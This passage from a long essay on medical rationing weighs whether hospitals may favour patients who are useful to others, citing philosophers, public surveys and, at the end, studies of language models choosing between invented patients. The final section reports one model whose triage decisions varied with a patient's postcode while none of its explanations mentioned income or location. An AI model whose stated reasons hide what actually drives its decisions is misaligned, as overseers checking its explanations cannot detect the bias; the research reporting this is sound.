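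Du Toit and Millum answer that treating people as means is wrong only if we treat them solely as means. A sweatshop owner treats workers this way if he lets them rest only because they then sew more clothes. But a hospital that counts indirect benefits also counts what each patient would gain. Du Toit and Millum add that respect for persons seems to require counting the sick child, who is a person too.

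This answers the objection as Kamm states it, but a formula can pass the sweatshop test too easily. The formula whose result was against treating patient B, even for free, included B's health. If refusing B is still wrong, it must be wrong for some reason other than a failure to consider B's interests.

### Whether medicine has a purpose of its own

The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that different goods should be distributed by different rules. On this view, votes should go to citizens, punishment to the guilty and medical care to the sick, and a patient's earnings are irrelevant to treatment because they belong to another part of life.

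Brock agrees that health care systems exist to promote health, but he doesn't think this settles the question. People give an institution its purpose and can change that purpose. Germany's first attempt at universal health care, in the nineteenth century, was partly meant to strengthen the state by making workers healthier. A society that decided its hospitals should serve both health and the economy might be acting wrongly, but it would not be misunderstanding what a hospital is. Patients already look beyond health when they choose the treatment that best suits the rest of their lives.

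In Kamm's version of the argument, we should use a resource to get the best outcome of the kind it was designed to produce. Suppose A, B and C will all die without a drug, and the hospital can give it to either A or B. B is a fast runner who could carry a share of it to C. Kamm would let the hospital choose B for this skill, because the drug itself would then save two people. If B were instead a doctor who could save C in some other way, she would not let the hospital choose B for that reason, because the drug itself would save only B.

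The philosopher James Griffin replied that a hospital distributes medical resources in general, including doctors, and that saving a surgeon is an excellent way to use them. Du Toit and Millum test the argument from purpose with the case of a parent who needs a drug to cure cystic fibrosis and whose sick child will die without the parent's care. If only benefits related to the drug's purpose count, the child's life counts if the child also has cystic fibrosis but not if the child has another fatal disease, and it is hard to see why the diagnosis should matter.

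A health service's purpose therefore gives little reason by itself to ignore other benefits, but the service can create such a reason by promising to treat people according to need. When American authorities allocate organs, for example, they consider each patient's medical condition, waiting time and distance from the organ. Du Toit and Millum accept that if donors reasonably expect the authorities to follow such rules, the authorities have some reason not to add usefulness to others as a criterion. They note that the authorities could announce a new policy in advance, but that fewer people might then donate.

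### Fairness to the patient who loses

Brock's main objection relies on the philosopher John Broome's distinction between having a claim to something and there being a good reason to provide it. A claim is "a duty owed to the candidate herself that she should have it". Many people believe that medical need creates a claim. The taxes an engineer will pay are a reason to provide treatment, but they do not give the engineer a claim to it. Since the engineer and the carer need treatment equally, their claims are equal, and a hospital that can treat only one should give both the same chance.

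Brock thinks a hospital may be right to favor one patient over another if that would do enough good for other people, but that it is still being unfair to the patient it passes over.

He also lets the surgeon's future patients affect the odds, because they too have a claim to rescue. In a choice between one patient and a surgeon who will save one other person, he would hold a lottery with proportional chances. If the odds follow the number of lives, the surgeon gets two chances in three in that lottery, and six in eight in the original case. The engineer appears to get no advantage, because the taxpayers who would benefit from the engineer's survival are not dying for lack of treatment.

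Du Toit and Millum suspect that the unfairness of preferring employed patients has other causes. One is that the policy can give more to people who already have more. But if the surgeon were competing with a millionaire on holiday, saving the surgeon would not worsen inequality. Counting indirect benefits can also help poorer patients. A physical disability keeps a manual labourer off work for longer than an office worker, so a hospital that counted lost work would put the labourer first for rehabilitation after a road accident.

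They also compare two cases in which C dies because the hospital saves D and E instead. In the first, the hospital treats D, who then nurses E back to health. In the second, D and E each need only half the dose that would save C, so the hospital can treat both. C seems to have the same complaint in both cases, which suggests that saving someone indirectly is not what makes a choice unfair.

This argument is persuasive about the sick child but gives little support for prioritising the engineer. Doing so would favour someone who is probably better off already. It would bring other people money instead of health, and spread the money so thinly that nobody gained anything comparable to what the carer lost. Du Toit and Millum recognise all three features as possible reasons to disregard a benefit.

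Persad and du Toit doubt that counting contribution would favour the rich as much as critics fear, because many chief executives are easy to replace. Their argument holds if a hospital measures what society would lose by a patient's death, as the friction cost method tries to do, but a forecast of earnings would put the chief executive first even if he or she were easy to replace.

### Drawing lots

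The ethicist James Childress concluded that hospitals should choose by lottery, or first come, first served, among patients whom treatment could save. As Braio summarises the argument, no committee can compare a promising poet with a dentist without prejudice or guesswork. Even if it could, it would reduce people to their social roles and destroy the trust patients place in doctors. If rich people faced the same odds as everyone else, they might also pay to end the shortage. And a refused patient could bear bad luck more easily than being judged to have low social value. Basson replied that refused patients will feel terrible however the hospital chooses.

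Childress also argued that people who did not know their own talents or social worth would choose a lottery. Peter Singer and his co-authors used much the same thought experiment to defend maximising QALYs. In the Surgeon case, the answer depends on who is included. If you are equally likely to be any of the three patients who need the medicine, you have a two-in-three chance of surviving if the hospital saves the two, and a one-in-three chance if it saves the surgeon. If you might also be one of the surgeon's five future patients, your chance is two in eight if the hospital saves the two and six in eight if it saves the surgeon. A coin toss would give you an even chance in both versions. We therefore can't use the thought experiment to decide whether indirect benefits should count, because we have to decide that before we know whom to include.

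*Choice and Chance in the Allocation of Medical Resources* (1984) disputes a different assumption, that there are no morally relevant differences among the candidates. But a lottery's defenders need not assume this. Brock accepts that the surgeon's skill is relevant and still thinks the other patients deserve a chance. The paper's other point is harder for them to answer, because there are many possible lotteries and choosing one requires a judgement about values. Brock's weighted lottery and Childress's equal one, for example, would give the surgeon quite different chances.

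In Rescher's combination of points and chance, the number of patients who enter the lottery determines how much each matters. Suppose ten treatments are available for 100 patients. If the 12 with the most points enter the lottery, each has an 83 per cent chance of treatment and the other 88 have none, so the points decide almost everything. If the top 50 enter, each has a 20 per cent chance, and luck matters much more. Rescher wanted a final group in which there was no major reason to prefer one patient to another, but he left it to the committee to decide what counted as a major reason.

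Childress allowed an exception for people who are indispensable to the community, such as a president in wartime. His test is whether we would take the treatment away from someone already receiving it to give it to that person. Braio objects that this does not settle whether a scientist close to curing cancer would qualify. The test fairly clearly excludes an engineer, since few people would disconnect one patient from a dialysis machine so that an engineer could use it.

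### Health workers in a pandemic

The American government's 2005 plan for an influenza pandemic gave first priority for vaccine to people who make vaccines and treatments and to people who deliver health care. These priorities have wide support, according to Du Toit and Millum, so they are a good test of the arguments against counting a patient's usefulness to others.

Kamm's runner example fits the vaccine-maker and the nurse who gives injections, because both bring the vaccine to people who need it. A nurse who looks after influenza patients on a ward is more like the surgeon, whom Kamm would not favour. Brock can say that the priority is unfair to everyone else but justified by the number of lives at stake. Childress could apply his exception for indispensable people, although a vaccine cannot be taken back. Du Toit and Millum need no exception, since they see the lives that health workers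 save as a large and important benefit.

How much others gain from vaccinating a worker depends on whether anyone else can do the job. Suppose a technician makes 2,000 doses of vaccine a day and would miss five days of work with influenza. If nobody else can run the machine, vaccinating the technician prevents the loss of 10,000 doses. If a colleague can take over, vaccinating the technician protects production no more than vaccinating anyone else.

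The technician has a much stronger case for priority than the highly paid engineer. An official can check whether the technician has the particular skill, without estimating everything a person might do for money. The skill is also scarce, while the engineer's employer can probably find another engineer within months. The technician's work is needed during the same few weeks as the vaccine, so the official doesn't have to predict the technician's next twenty years of work.

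Vaccinating the technician first also helps provide health care to the people who have to wait. A laundry worker may get a dose sooner as a result, whereas the carer who dies so that the engineer can live gets nothing from the engineer's taxes.

These conditions limit who gets priority, even among health workers. A cleaner without whom a ward has to close would qualify, but a well-paid cosmetic surgeon whose clinic has shut for the pandemic would not. The conditions are also harder to meet in intensive care, because a nurse ill enough to need a ventilator may not recover in time to help anyone during the same outbreak.

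### Choosing a treatment and choosing a patient

Brock thinks usefulness matters more, and is less unfair to count, the further a decision is from individual patients. Legislators who divide money among hospitals, roads and schools should consider everything the money would achieve. People judge roads by several kinds of benefit, so counting only the health benefits of hospitals would put hospitals at a disadvantage. No patient loses out to a more useful patient at this stage.

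Dividing a health budget among diseases is harder. Treatment for drug or alcohol addiction helps patients and also gets many of them back to work. One could argue that counting this benefit does not rank any person above another, because the benefit comes from treating the disease, whoever the patient is. Brock points out that addiction causes lost work only among people who have jobs or would otherwise have them. An official who counts lost work then has a reason to fund programmes for people of working age ahead of programmes for the elderly, which again unfairly ranks some people above others.

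A labour ministry could pay for the extra treatment, leaving the health ministry to consider only health. Brock finds this distinction artificial because the same patients still get more treatment. Persad and du Toit think dividing duties this way can also be wasteful. In their example, a health ministry introduces an insect-eating species to reduce malaria, and the environment ministry then pays to exterminate it to protect other wildlife.

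Brock gives three reasons to ignore usefulness when choosing between two patients. The hospital is comparing people, not treatments. It is distributing medical care itself, not money that could have gone to something else. And seriously ill patients need to trust that their doctors care about their medical needs above all. Persad and du Toit accept that doctors may have a special duty to put those needs first, but argue that health policymakers do not.

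In the scenario, officials would choose the formula and an AI system would apply it, so no doctor would have to judge a patient's usefulness. The problem of trust could remain, though, because patients would know that their doctor had to follow the ranking. Brock's other two reasons would apply just as they do when a doctor chooses.

When an agency decides whether to fund a drug, a retired patient could benefit if other patients' work counts in favor of funding it. If treatment were rationed by each patient's predicted economic contribution, the retired patient would have to compete with those patients for it.

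### Where the two sides part

All these writers can agree that saving the surgeon does the most good, but they disagree about what the hospital owes the two patients who would die. Brock thinks they deserve a chance of being saved, even if it is only two in eight. Crouch's reasoning rules out that chance, because whenever the two patients won the lottery, four more people would die than necessary.

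They also disagree about how indirect a benefit can be and still count. Suppose that the engineer would pay £200,000 more in tax than the carer over twenty years. That is less than a penny for each of 30 million taxpayers, and it seems absurd to let someone die for it. But a government can pool the money and spend it on treatment. If a fifth of it reached the NHS, and the NHS produced a QALY for every £13,000, the engineer's extra tax would buy about three QALYs for other patients. Persad and du Toit argue that some of the people who gain this way may themselves be poor or ill, and that ignoring them is also a choice.

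An opponent can answer that another engineer would probably fill the job and pay the same taxes, that the forecast may be wrong, and that the government may spend the money on something else. These are good reasons to give the three QALYs much less weight than the lives of the surgeon's patients, but not to give them no weight at all. Brock thinks a society could give indirect benefits some weight, but less than direct ones, and he sees no principled way to decide how much.

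## Equal standing and public attitudes to ranking by contribution

Brock would give a patient's usefulness to others a little weight, but most survey respondents would give economic contribution none. In an Australian survey that John McKie and Jeff Richardson published in 2011, 87 per cent of respondents strongly disagreed with giving people who contribute more to society higher priority in the public health service. In *Meaning, medicine, and merit* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen cites this figure and asks what could justify such resistance. Many people feel that the ranking violates equality, but he finds it surprisingly hard to say how.

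### Whom the public would treat first

Opposition depends on the kind of contribution. Only 39.2 per cent of McKie and Richardson's respondents strongly disagreed with priority for parents of young children. There was also some support for counting care of elderly relatives as a contribution, but little for giving high taxpayers priority for ordinary services, organ transplants or very costly drugs.

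McKie and Richardson then ran a follow-up survey that described the benefits to other people as certain, identifiable and related to health, and explained what society would lose by ignoring those benefits. Support for giving high taxpayers priority rose significantly. Some respondents seem to have doubted that a government would spend the extra tax on anything useful, so the first survey may have measured distrust of government as well as beliefs about fairness. Both surveys were pilot studies.

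In an earlier study, published in 1992, Linda Skitka and Philip Tetlock found milder disapproval. People rated how appropriate it was to set priorities by contributions to the community on a scale from −8 to +8. The average was −2.18, about a quarter of the way from neutral to complete disapproval.

The most detailed figures come from Germany. *Citizen Participation in Patient Prioritization Policy Decisions* (Diederich, Swait and Wirsik, 2012) uses face-to-face interviews from 2009 with a representative sample of 2,031 adults. The interviewers named 18 groups of patients and asked whether it was justifiable to treat each group before everyone else. The table shows some of the answers.

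| Group | Said priority was justifiable |
|---|---|
| Patients with a life-threatening disease | 93.7% |
| Children | 72.5% |
| People with children | 46.4% |
| People with social responsibilities, such as caring for relatives | 31.4% |
| People of working age | 14.4% |
| People active in the community, such as volunteers | 5.9% |
| People with a high level of professional responsibility | 5.8% |
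| Unemployed people | 4.8% |
| People with a high income | 1.6% |

On these figures, far more Germans would favour the carer in the opening case than the engineer, though most would favour neither. Interviewers told respondents who asked what priority meant that other patients might have to wait or receive less, not that they would go untreated. Opposition might have been even stronger if respondents had been told that lower-priority patients would die.

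The same respondents also ranked imaginary patients, three at a time, who differed in six characteristics. The severity of the illness accounted for half of the total influence on their choices, and occupation for less than 5 per cent. Occupation's small influence favoured patients whom the scenario would rank lower. According to the researchers' model, if three patients differ only in occupation, an unskilled worker or long-term unemployed person has a 35 per cent chance of being put first, compared with 32 per cent for a chief executive, doctor or lawyer.

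Most people would not count usefulness to others, even when choosing between two equally sick patients. Rogge and Kittel (2016), in *Who Shall Not Be Treated*, analysed a 2011 survey about two such patients who need heart surgery, only one of whom has a young child. Of 36,199 people in 28 countries, 39.7 per cent would operate on the parent first, and the rest thought that having a child should make no difference. The analysis left out the few who preferred the other patient. Support for treating the parent first ranged from 19 per cent in the Netherlands to 73 per cent in the Philippines. The survey did not cover earnings, which are much less popular than parenthood as a reason for priority in the German and Australian results.

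### When an AI system makes the choice

People might object less to a ranking if no person had to judge the patients. Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, a pilot survey of 172 British adults. They told some participants that a transplant committee would choose who received a liver, and others that an AI system would. Each participant then judged whether 13 facts about a patient should affect priority. Most thought that future contribution to society was irrelevant, and who was choosing made very little difference to their answers.

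Sixty-nine per cent of participants found it acceptable to use AI to allocate livers, and 82 per cent expected it to be less biased than people. But 62 per cent agreed that it would dehumanise health care, and 87 per cent wanted a transplant committee to be able to override it. An AI system might therefore ease the worry about prejudice that the Seattle committee prompted, without making contribution a more acceptable criterion. The sample was small, and the researchers describe the answers as relatively intuitive rather than considered.

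Public opposition could also lead to deaths if fewer people donate organs for transplant. About one survey participant in ten said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI helped to allocate them. The survey did not measure how people would react to a system that gave high earners priority.

### Looking for the objection in theories of equality

A majority can be wrong, and opinions in the Australian follow-up changed with the question asked. Mogensen therefore tests the public's reaction against several theories of equality. He considers a limited proposal in which a public health service would use contribution alongside need and cost, and perhaps only to break ties. He defines contribution as anything that makes a patient useful to others, including a surgeon's skill, a high earner's taxes and a volunteer's work.

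In Mogensen's example, a hospital can treat either Arkady or Baruq, who would benefit equally. Treating Arkady would also help two other people, Cathy and Desmond, while treating Baruq would help nobody else. Under utilitarianism, the right choice is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's equally, so the hospital should clearly treat Arkady. If it tossed a coin instead, Mogensen asks, wouldn't it be acting as if Cathy and Desmond did not matter?

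Many people think that utilitarianism gives too little weight to how well-being is distributed, and fear that the ranking would widen existing gaps. Mogensen answers with an example in which Arkady starts with a well-being of 4, Baruq with 2, and Cathy and Desmond with 0. The treatment raises the well-being of whichever patient gets it by 2, and treating Arkady also raises Cathy's and Desmond's by 1 each.

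| | Arkady | Baruq | Cathy | Desmond | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Arkady | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Treat Baruq | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and 0 means that everyone has the same amount. It is the sum of the differences between every pair of people, divided by the number of people times their total well-being. That sum is 16 in both rows. Treating Arkady gives 16 ÷ (4 × 10), or 0.40, and treating Baruq gives 16 ÷ (4 × 8), or 0.50. By this measure, the outcome is more equal if the hospital treats Arkady, even though he was already better off than Baruq.

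The example shows that the ranking need not increase inequality, which is all Mogensen claims. But the result depends on the numbers and the measure. If Cathy and Desmond gained only 0.5 each, the coefficient would be 0.50 whichever patient the hospital treated, and if they gained less, treating Arkady would make inequality worse. Treating Arkady also leaves a wider gap between the best-off and worst-off person, 5 instead of 4. For the ranking to reduce inequality in practice, a government would have to spend the engineer's extra taxes on people who are worse off than the patients it refuses, and those people would have to gain a lot.

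Luck egalitarians object to inequalities that result from luck, but not to those that result from people's own choices. An engineer's talent depends partly on birth and schooling, so on this view it looks unfair to reward it with medical care. Mogensen replies that Cathy and Desmond may also be badly off through bad luck, in which case treating Arkady reduces the overall effect of luck. A luck egalitarian can insist that a hospital must never favour someone for a lucky advantage, even to reduce the effect of luck elsewhere. But a coin toss also lets luck decide who is treated, and few people would call that unequal.

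The two kinds of luck differ, however, because a coin toss gives everyone the same chance whatever their past luck, while a ranking by earnings would keep putting the same people last.

Walzer's view that medical care should go to the sick, whatever their success elsewhere in life, seems to rule out ranking patients by economic contribution. Mogensen sees some truth in this view but finds two problems with it. First, when two patients are equally sick, a health service has to choose between them on some basis other than need, and Walzer's theory does not explain why a lottery would be acceptable and usefulness would not. Second, medical care would still serve medical ends if the service counted only usefulness to health, for instance by favouring high earners in order to spend their taxes on care for the worst-off.

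Defenders of lotteries say that an equal chance is a fair substitute when patients cannot share a treatment, because it partly satisfies each patient's claim. Mogensen doubts this. If a court tossed a coin to decide whether to give you a fair trial and you lost, your right would not have been partly satisfied. The comparison is not quite fair to the lottery's defenders, because a court can give everyone a fair trial, whereas a hospital with one treatment and two patients has to refuse somebody.

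The last theory Mogensen tests is relational equality, which the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Samuel Scheffler defend. It holds that equality is mainly about how citizens treat one another rather than how much each has. On this view, the ranking is wrong because it makes less useful patients second-class citizens. Mogensen again sees some truth here, but thinks the complaint needs a deeper explanation. If two people run a market stall together and one pockets all the profits, the other can complain of not being treated as an equal. But this is unjust because one partner took more than a fair share. Someone who says the ranking treats patients as unequals must likewise explain what is unfair about it.

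### What the ranking would express

Mogensen finds one exception to that demand. If someone tells you outright that you are beneath them, they fail to treat you as an equal, and the wrong needs no deeper explanation. He argues that ranking by contribution is wrong in a similar way, because of what it expresses about the people it puts last, and he calls this a semiotic objection.

A practice can convey a message that nobody intended. Mogensen imagines a cartoon, drawn during deep cuts to public services, that shows a finance minister posed like Saturn in Goya's painting of Saturn eating his son. Because the painting is famous and people see the resemblance, the cartoon depicts the government as preying on the people it should protect, even if the cartoonist never meant to copy Goya. Mogensen borrows another example from the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman. If unprejudiced American police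 officers single out Black people on the basis of accurate statistics, the practice still conveys the message that Black people are natural criminals, because it resembles a familiar racist stereotype.

Mogensen thinks ranking by contribution carries its message because of two features of British life. The first is that every citizen can claim health care from the community through the NHS, so receiving it is part of being an equal member. Aneurin Bevan, the minister who founded the service, refused to charge even well-off patients because he feared "a two-standard health service". The second is the widespread belief that talented and productive people deserve to be better off.

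A ranking that put high earners first would look like a reward for merit, so it would represent some citizens as more deserving than others of medical treatment, which is supposed to mark them all as equals. Officials could not avoid this by explaining that they only wanted more tax revenue, or that they were comparing people's contributions and not the value of their lives.

Mogensen thinks this also explains why people object less to giving parents priority. People don't usually see having a young child as a sign of talent or hard work, so putting parents first looks less like rewarding merit.

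### Other explanations for the survey results

The gap between parents and other contributors in the Australian figures may have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve merit. A child needs a parent far more than any taxpayer needs the engineer, which fits Du Toit and Millum's distinction between large and very small benefits.

The follow-up survey supports this simpler explanation. More respondents accepted putting high taxpayers first when the benefits to others were certain and related to health, even though the policy looks just as much like a reward for merit in that case. If their main concern had been the policy's message, better information about the benefits should have made less difference.

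The German results also fit poorly with Mogensen's account. Giving unemployed people priority would not look like a reward for merit, but only 4.8 per cent of respondents found it justifiable, slightly fewer than supported priority for people with high professional responsibility. Many respondents may simply believe that illness should decide who goes first. In the liver survey from Britain, the country Mogensen has in mind, most participants would give priority to patients who had drunk less alcohol. That looks rather like a reward for good conduct, although some participants may have been thinking of the patients' medical prospects.

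The surveys give Mogensen's answer little support. They don't refute it, because he is looking for a good reason to oppose the ranking, and people can oppose it for other reasons.

### Changing the message, and giving abroad

Mogensen describes objections of this kind as both powerful and flimsy. They are powerful because people are very sensitive to status, which affects their self-respect, happiness and even health. He leaves readers to judge whether the objection outweighs the good that the ranking might do.

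The objection is flimsy because it applies only to the message the ranking sends. If a practice does good and its only fault is an insulting message, the natural response is to change the message and keep the practice. Britain could do this by giving up the idea that health care is owed to every citizen, but Mogensen considers that idea one of the great achievements of the past century and would keep it. The other way is to weaken the belief in merit, which he favours anyway because he thinks the belief turns social life into a competition. He does not say that anyone must do so, since other goals may matter more.

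The objection also applies only where people understand health care as a mark of citizenship. Mogensen discusses a donor choosing between programmes that treat parasitic worms in India and in sub-Saharan Africa. The donor might prefer India because its economy is growing faster, so each healthy worker there adds more to other people's wealth over time. Mogensen thinks this is arguably unobjectionable, because the donor and the patients belong to different societies and share no such understanding of health care. If the ranking were wrong because it used people as mere means, it would be just as wrong for a private donor as for a government.

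Many people would feel uneasy about the donor's choice too. Mogensen suggests that they are projecting a meaning from their own society onto a place where it does not apply, like a Western traveller disturbed by a swastika on a Buddhist temple in Korea.

His own theory gives a reason to doubt this. If a practice can take its meaning from something it resembles, a rich European who ranks Indian and African patients by productivity may remind people of how colonial powers ranked whole populations. Donors and patients on different continents know that history, so they may share enough context for the choice to be insulting.

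The theory also implies that ranking patients by predicted earnings is less objectionable when a private insurer does it than when the NHS does. Where people already get medical care through a job or by paying for it, care is a weaker sign of equal citizenship, so refusing it conveys less about a person's standing. This implication is uncomfortable because the patients the insurer refused would lose just as much.

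### A score that patients never see

Mogensen holds that a practice gets its meaning from the resemblances the relevant audience notices. He also leans towards the view that a demeaning message is wrong only if it offends someone. If an AI system ranked patients by a score that only a few officials knew about, patients would notice nothing and take no offence, so his objection would hardly apply. Yet most people would probably think a secret ranking is worse than a published one.

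One explanation is that secrecy is a separate wrong, because patients cannot challenge a criterion they do not know about. On this explanation, a health service that hid its score to avoid the wrong of offending patients would still wrong them by keeping it secret. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* discusses a related practice, using an algorithm to give some patients lower priority because of how they are likely to behave. It argues that health services should, where practical, tell the public about policies that affect them, but warns that people may see such predictions as unjustified even if the reasoning behind them is sound.

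Mogensen could also reply that secrets come out, as the age limit in Britain's liver score eventually did. But he allows that an interpretation can give a practice a demeaning meaning for the first time, by making people see a resemblance they had missed. This has the strange implication that a newspaper that exposed the score would have helped to create the insult. It seems more natural to say that patients would have learned how the health service had been treating them all along.

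His account deals better with a ranking that nobody planned. Suppose developers train a model on past decisions and it learns to favour high earners. Because intentions do not determine the message, the developers could not excuse the ranking by saying they never meant to reward merit. Patients who knew of this pattern could reasonably take it as a judgement of who deserved care.

### What disabled patients would lose

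Disabled people could object to the ranking even if Britain stopped believing in merit and nobody found the ranking insulting any more. Suppose that 100 patients need a treatment to survive and a hospital can treat 50. Twenty of the patients have disabilities that keep them out of paid work, and the other 80 all have higher forecast earnings. Fifty patients would survive under either a lottery or a ranking by forecast earnings, but the lottery would save about ten of the disabled patients and the ranking would save none.

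Mogensen could answer, as he does with Arkady and Baruq, that other people who are badly off may gain. The survivors' taxes might pay for better support for disabled people elsewhere. But that depends on how the government spends the money, and the disabled patients who died would not benefit. Measured inequality across the whole population can fall even when all the deaths occur in one group.

Some disabled people have low forecasts because employers will not hire them or adapt the workplace. The ranking would turn that earlier unfairness into a reason to refuse them treatment. This resembles John Harris's double jeopardy objection to QALYs, but the usual repair of counting every year of life equally would not help a patient whose low score comes from earnings rather than health.

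This may be the deeper explanation that Mogensen asks of relational egalitarians. Whatever message it conveyed, the ranking would treat disabled patients as second-class citizens because it would add to a disadvantage that others had already unfairly imposed on them. The same reasoning applies to the carer if society relies on unpaid care and then ranks the people who provide it lower because they have no salary.

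An explanation based on earlier injustice does not cover everyone whom the ranking would put last. A man who chose to retire at 50, while healthy, and live on his savings has suffered no such injustice, but his forecast earnings are zero. If refusing him treatment for that reason is also unfair, there must be another explanation, such as the message that Mogensen describes or Brock's idea that patients with equal needs have equal claims.

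## How language models choose between patients

The scenario assumes that officials tell an AI system to favour productive patients. A hospital could instead describe two patients to a language model, a general AI system trained on text, and ask which one to treat without saying whom to favour. Researchers have run several such tests with invented patients. None compares forecasts of lifetime earnings, but some vary related facts, such as working hours, income, job or insurance.

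### Age, drinking, dependants and working hours

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in age, how much they drank before they fell ill, and how many dependent children they had. Each model made all 14 choices 60 times, and the researchers compared the results with people's choices in an earlier study.

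Like most people, the models mostly favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less consistent about dependants, the only one of the three facts that concerns a patient's usefulness to others. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the patient with fewer dependants. GPT-4o chose the patient with more when nothing else differed, but it always preferred a childless 18-year-old to a 32-year-old with two children. When the researchers described the two patients in the opposite order, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its choice in five of the 14 cases, GPT-4o in one and Gemini 2.5 Pro in none.

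Another set of choices comes closer to economic contribution because it includes how many hours a week each patient could work after the transplant. In one, the first patient could work 30 hours, would gain 20 years of life, had waited 5 years and had two elderly dependants. The second could work 40 hours, would gain 5 years of life, had waited 3 years and had no dependants. Across these choices, the models gave more weight than people did to working hours and years of life gained, and less to waiting time.

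This suggests that models may favour productive patients more than the public does, but it is weak evidence. The patients differed in several ways at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of working hours. Working hours may also reflect a patient's health. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), one participant used them as a sign of how good a patient's life would be after the transplant.

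### Coin tosses and blame

Dickerson and colleagues also let people and models toss a coin instead of choosing a patient. People often did, but most models almost never chose the coin or the options that replaced it in other tests, such as saying they needed more information. The models' answers varied much less than people's. About 17 per cent of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent of the models', depending on the model. A doctor who asked a model the same question repeatedly could easily mistake this consistency for a sign that the question had a clear answer.

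*The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, a later paper by three members of the team (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), reports almost the opposite result. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. In their main experiment, two patients needed a kidney, and one had a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use.

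Models and people held patients with harmful habits about equally responsible for their behaviour, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But 67.6 per cent of people gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, while models did so 9.4 per cent of the time with extended reasoning and 24.7 per cent without it. Models mostly chose at random instead. They also rated deciding by past behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 compared with 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

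Rewording the random option as a coin toss made no difference. Hosseini and colleagues think the two studies disagree because patients in the earlier one differed in ways that could affect their medical prospects, while patients in the later one had the same prospects and differed only in their past conduct. When models with extended reasoning blamed a patient but still chose at random, their written reasoning usually mentioned the blame and gave equal treatment as the reason for setting it aside.

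The engineer and the carer in the opening case are also equally ill and equally likely to recover, so many models might recommend a lottery for them too. This is a guess, because the researchers did not vary earnings. There were also exceptions when patients differed in how much they were to blame for their illness. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the harmful habit and never chose at random. The results show that a hospital can't predict how a model will allocate treatment from its stated moral opinions alone.

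### Equal shares and rare diseases

Equal treatment can harm some patients. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 invented cases about real rare diseases. In each case, the model had to choose between two medically defensible actions that served different principles. The four principles were improving the patient's health, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's decisions, and justice, which here meant distributing scarce resources fairly.

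All 11 models ranked justice first, choosing it in 57 to 70 per cent of the cases where it was one of the two options. Justice can mean several things, and the models mostly favoured spreading resources equally. They were less likely to favour the patients with the greatest need.

Suppose a health fund has $10 million for 1,000 patients, so an equal share is $10,000. That may cover a year's treatment for a common illness, but a child with a rare genetic disease may need a gene therapy that costs $2 million. An equal share would buy that child no useful treatment. A rule based on need might put the child first, particularly if the disease will soon cause permanent damage. But the therapy would use up the shares of 200 patients, so the models' preference for equal shares has some justification.

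The preference for justice may partly reflect how the researchers set up the cases. A committee made the decision in nearly all the cases that involved justice, and the models' choices varied with who was deciding. When an individual decided instead of a committee, the odds that OpenAI's GPT models would choose to respect the patient's wishes were 5.7 times as high. A model that did so in half of the committee cases would do so in about 85 per cent of the individual ones. A hospital could therefore change a model's advice about the same patient by describing itself as a budget committee. Another limitation is that an older model, GPT-4.1, wrote the first drafts of the cases, although people with medical or biomedical training reviewed them.

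### One sentence about income

Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, tested a choice close to the one between the engineer and the carer. They told four models about two patients who would each gain about 20 QALYs if treatment worked. Treatment had an 85 per cent chance of working for Person A and an 82.5 per cent chance for Person B, so the expected gain was about 17 QALYs for A and 16.5 for B. They instructed the models to focus on clinical considerations and asked each one how strongly it would favour each patient.

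The researchers then added a sentence about the patients' circumstances and asked again. In one version, B came from a lower-income background than A. In another, B was the main carer for someone else.

All four models favoured B more when B was the poorer patient, the carer or a parent, even though B's medical prospects were slightly worse. On these results, the carer in the opening case would gain an advantage over the engineer, the reverse of what happens there. GPT-5-mini also switched its first choice to B almost every time the researchers described A's background as privileged and B's as disadvantaged.

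The effect shrank when the gap between the patients grew from 0.5 to 1.25 expected QALYs, and there was no meaningful change at a gap of 5. It also depended on whether a model could see its own first answer. GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2.5 tended to move towards the disadvantaged patient when they could see it, but typically not when they answered afresh. DeepSeek V4 Flash often moved more when it answered afresh.

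Gibson and colleagues suggest that repeating a question with one new fact implies that the fact should matter. Hospital staff keep adding to patients' records, so a new note about someone's household could similarly change a recommendation even if the illness hadn't changed.

### The same symptoms in richer and poorer patients

Other researchers have tested whether a patient's status affects how urgently a model recommends care. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models one set of symptoms, two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, which can be signs of dangerous pressure inside the skull. Wong added a sentence about the patient's circumstances, asked each question 30 times, and counted how often the model recommended an emergency room. The last column shows the gap after Wong told the models to ignore the patient's job, insurance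 and home.

| Model | Sent least often | Sent most often | Gap | Gap after instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Lives in a nicer postcode, 23% | Uninsured or in public housing, 73% | 50 points | 17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Private insurance through a job in finance, 63% | Uninsured, 100% | 37 points | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Two jobs and no insurance, 87% | Uninsured, 100% | 13 points | 7 points |

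Gemini and Claude were more likely to send poorer patients to hospital. GPT's result is much less clear, because the gap comes from four answers out of 30 and the patient GPT sent least often was also poor.

Gemini's decisions also varied with the patient's postal code. It sent 75.1 per cent of patients from low-income areas to the emergency room and 63.7 per cent of those from high-income areas, and the gap was in the same direction in all six pairs of areas. The other two models showed no reliable difference. The instruction roughly halved Gemini's gap, from 11.4 percentage points to 5.8. None of Gemini's 2,100 answers in this part of the test mentioned income, cost or location, so anyone checking only the explanations would have missed the pattern.

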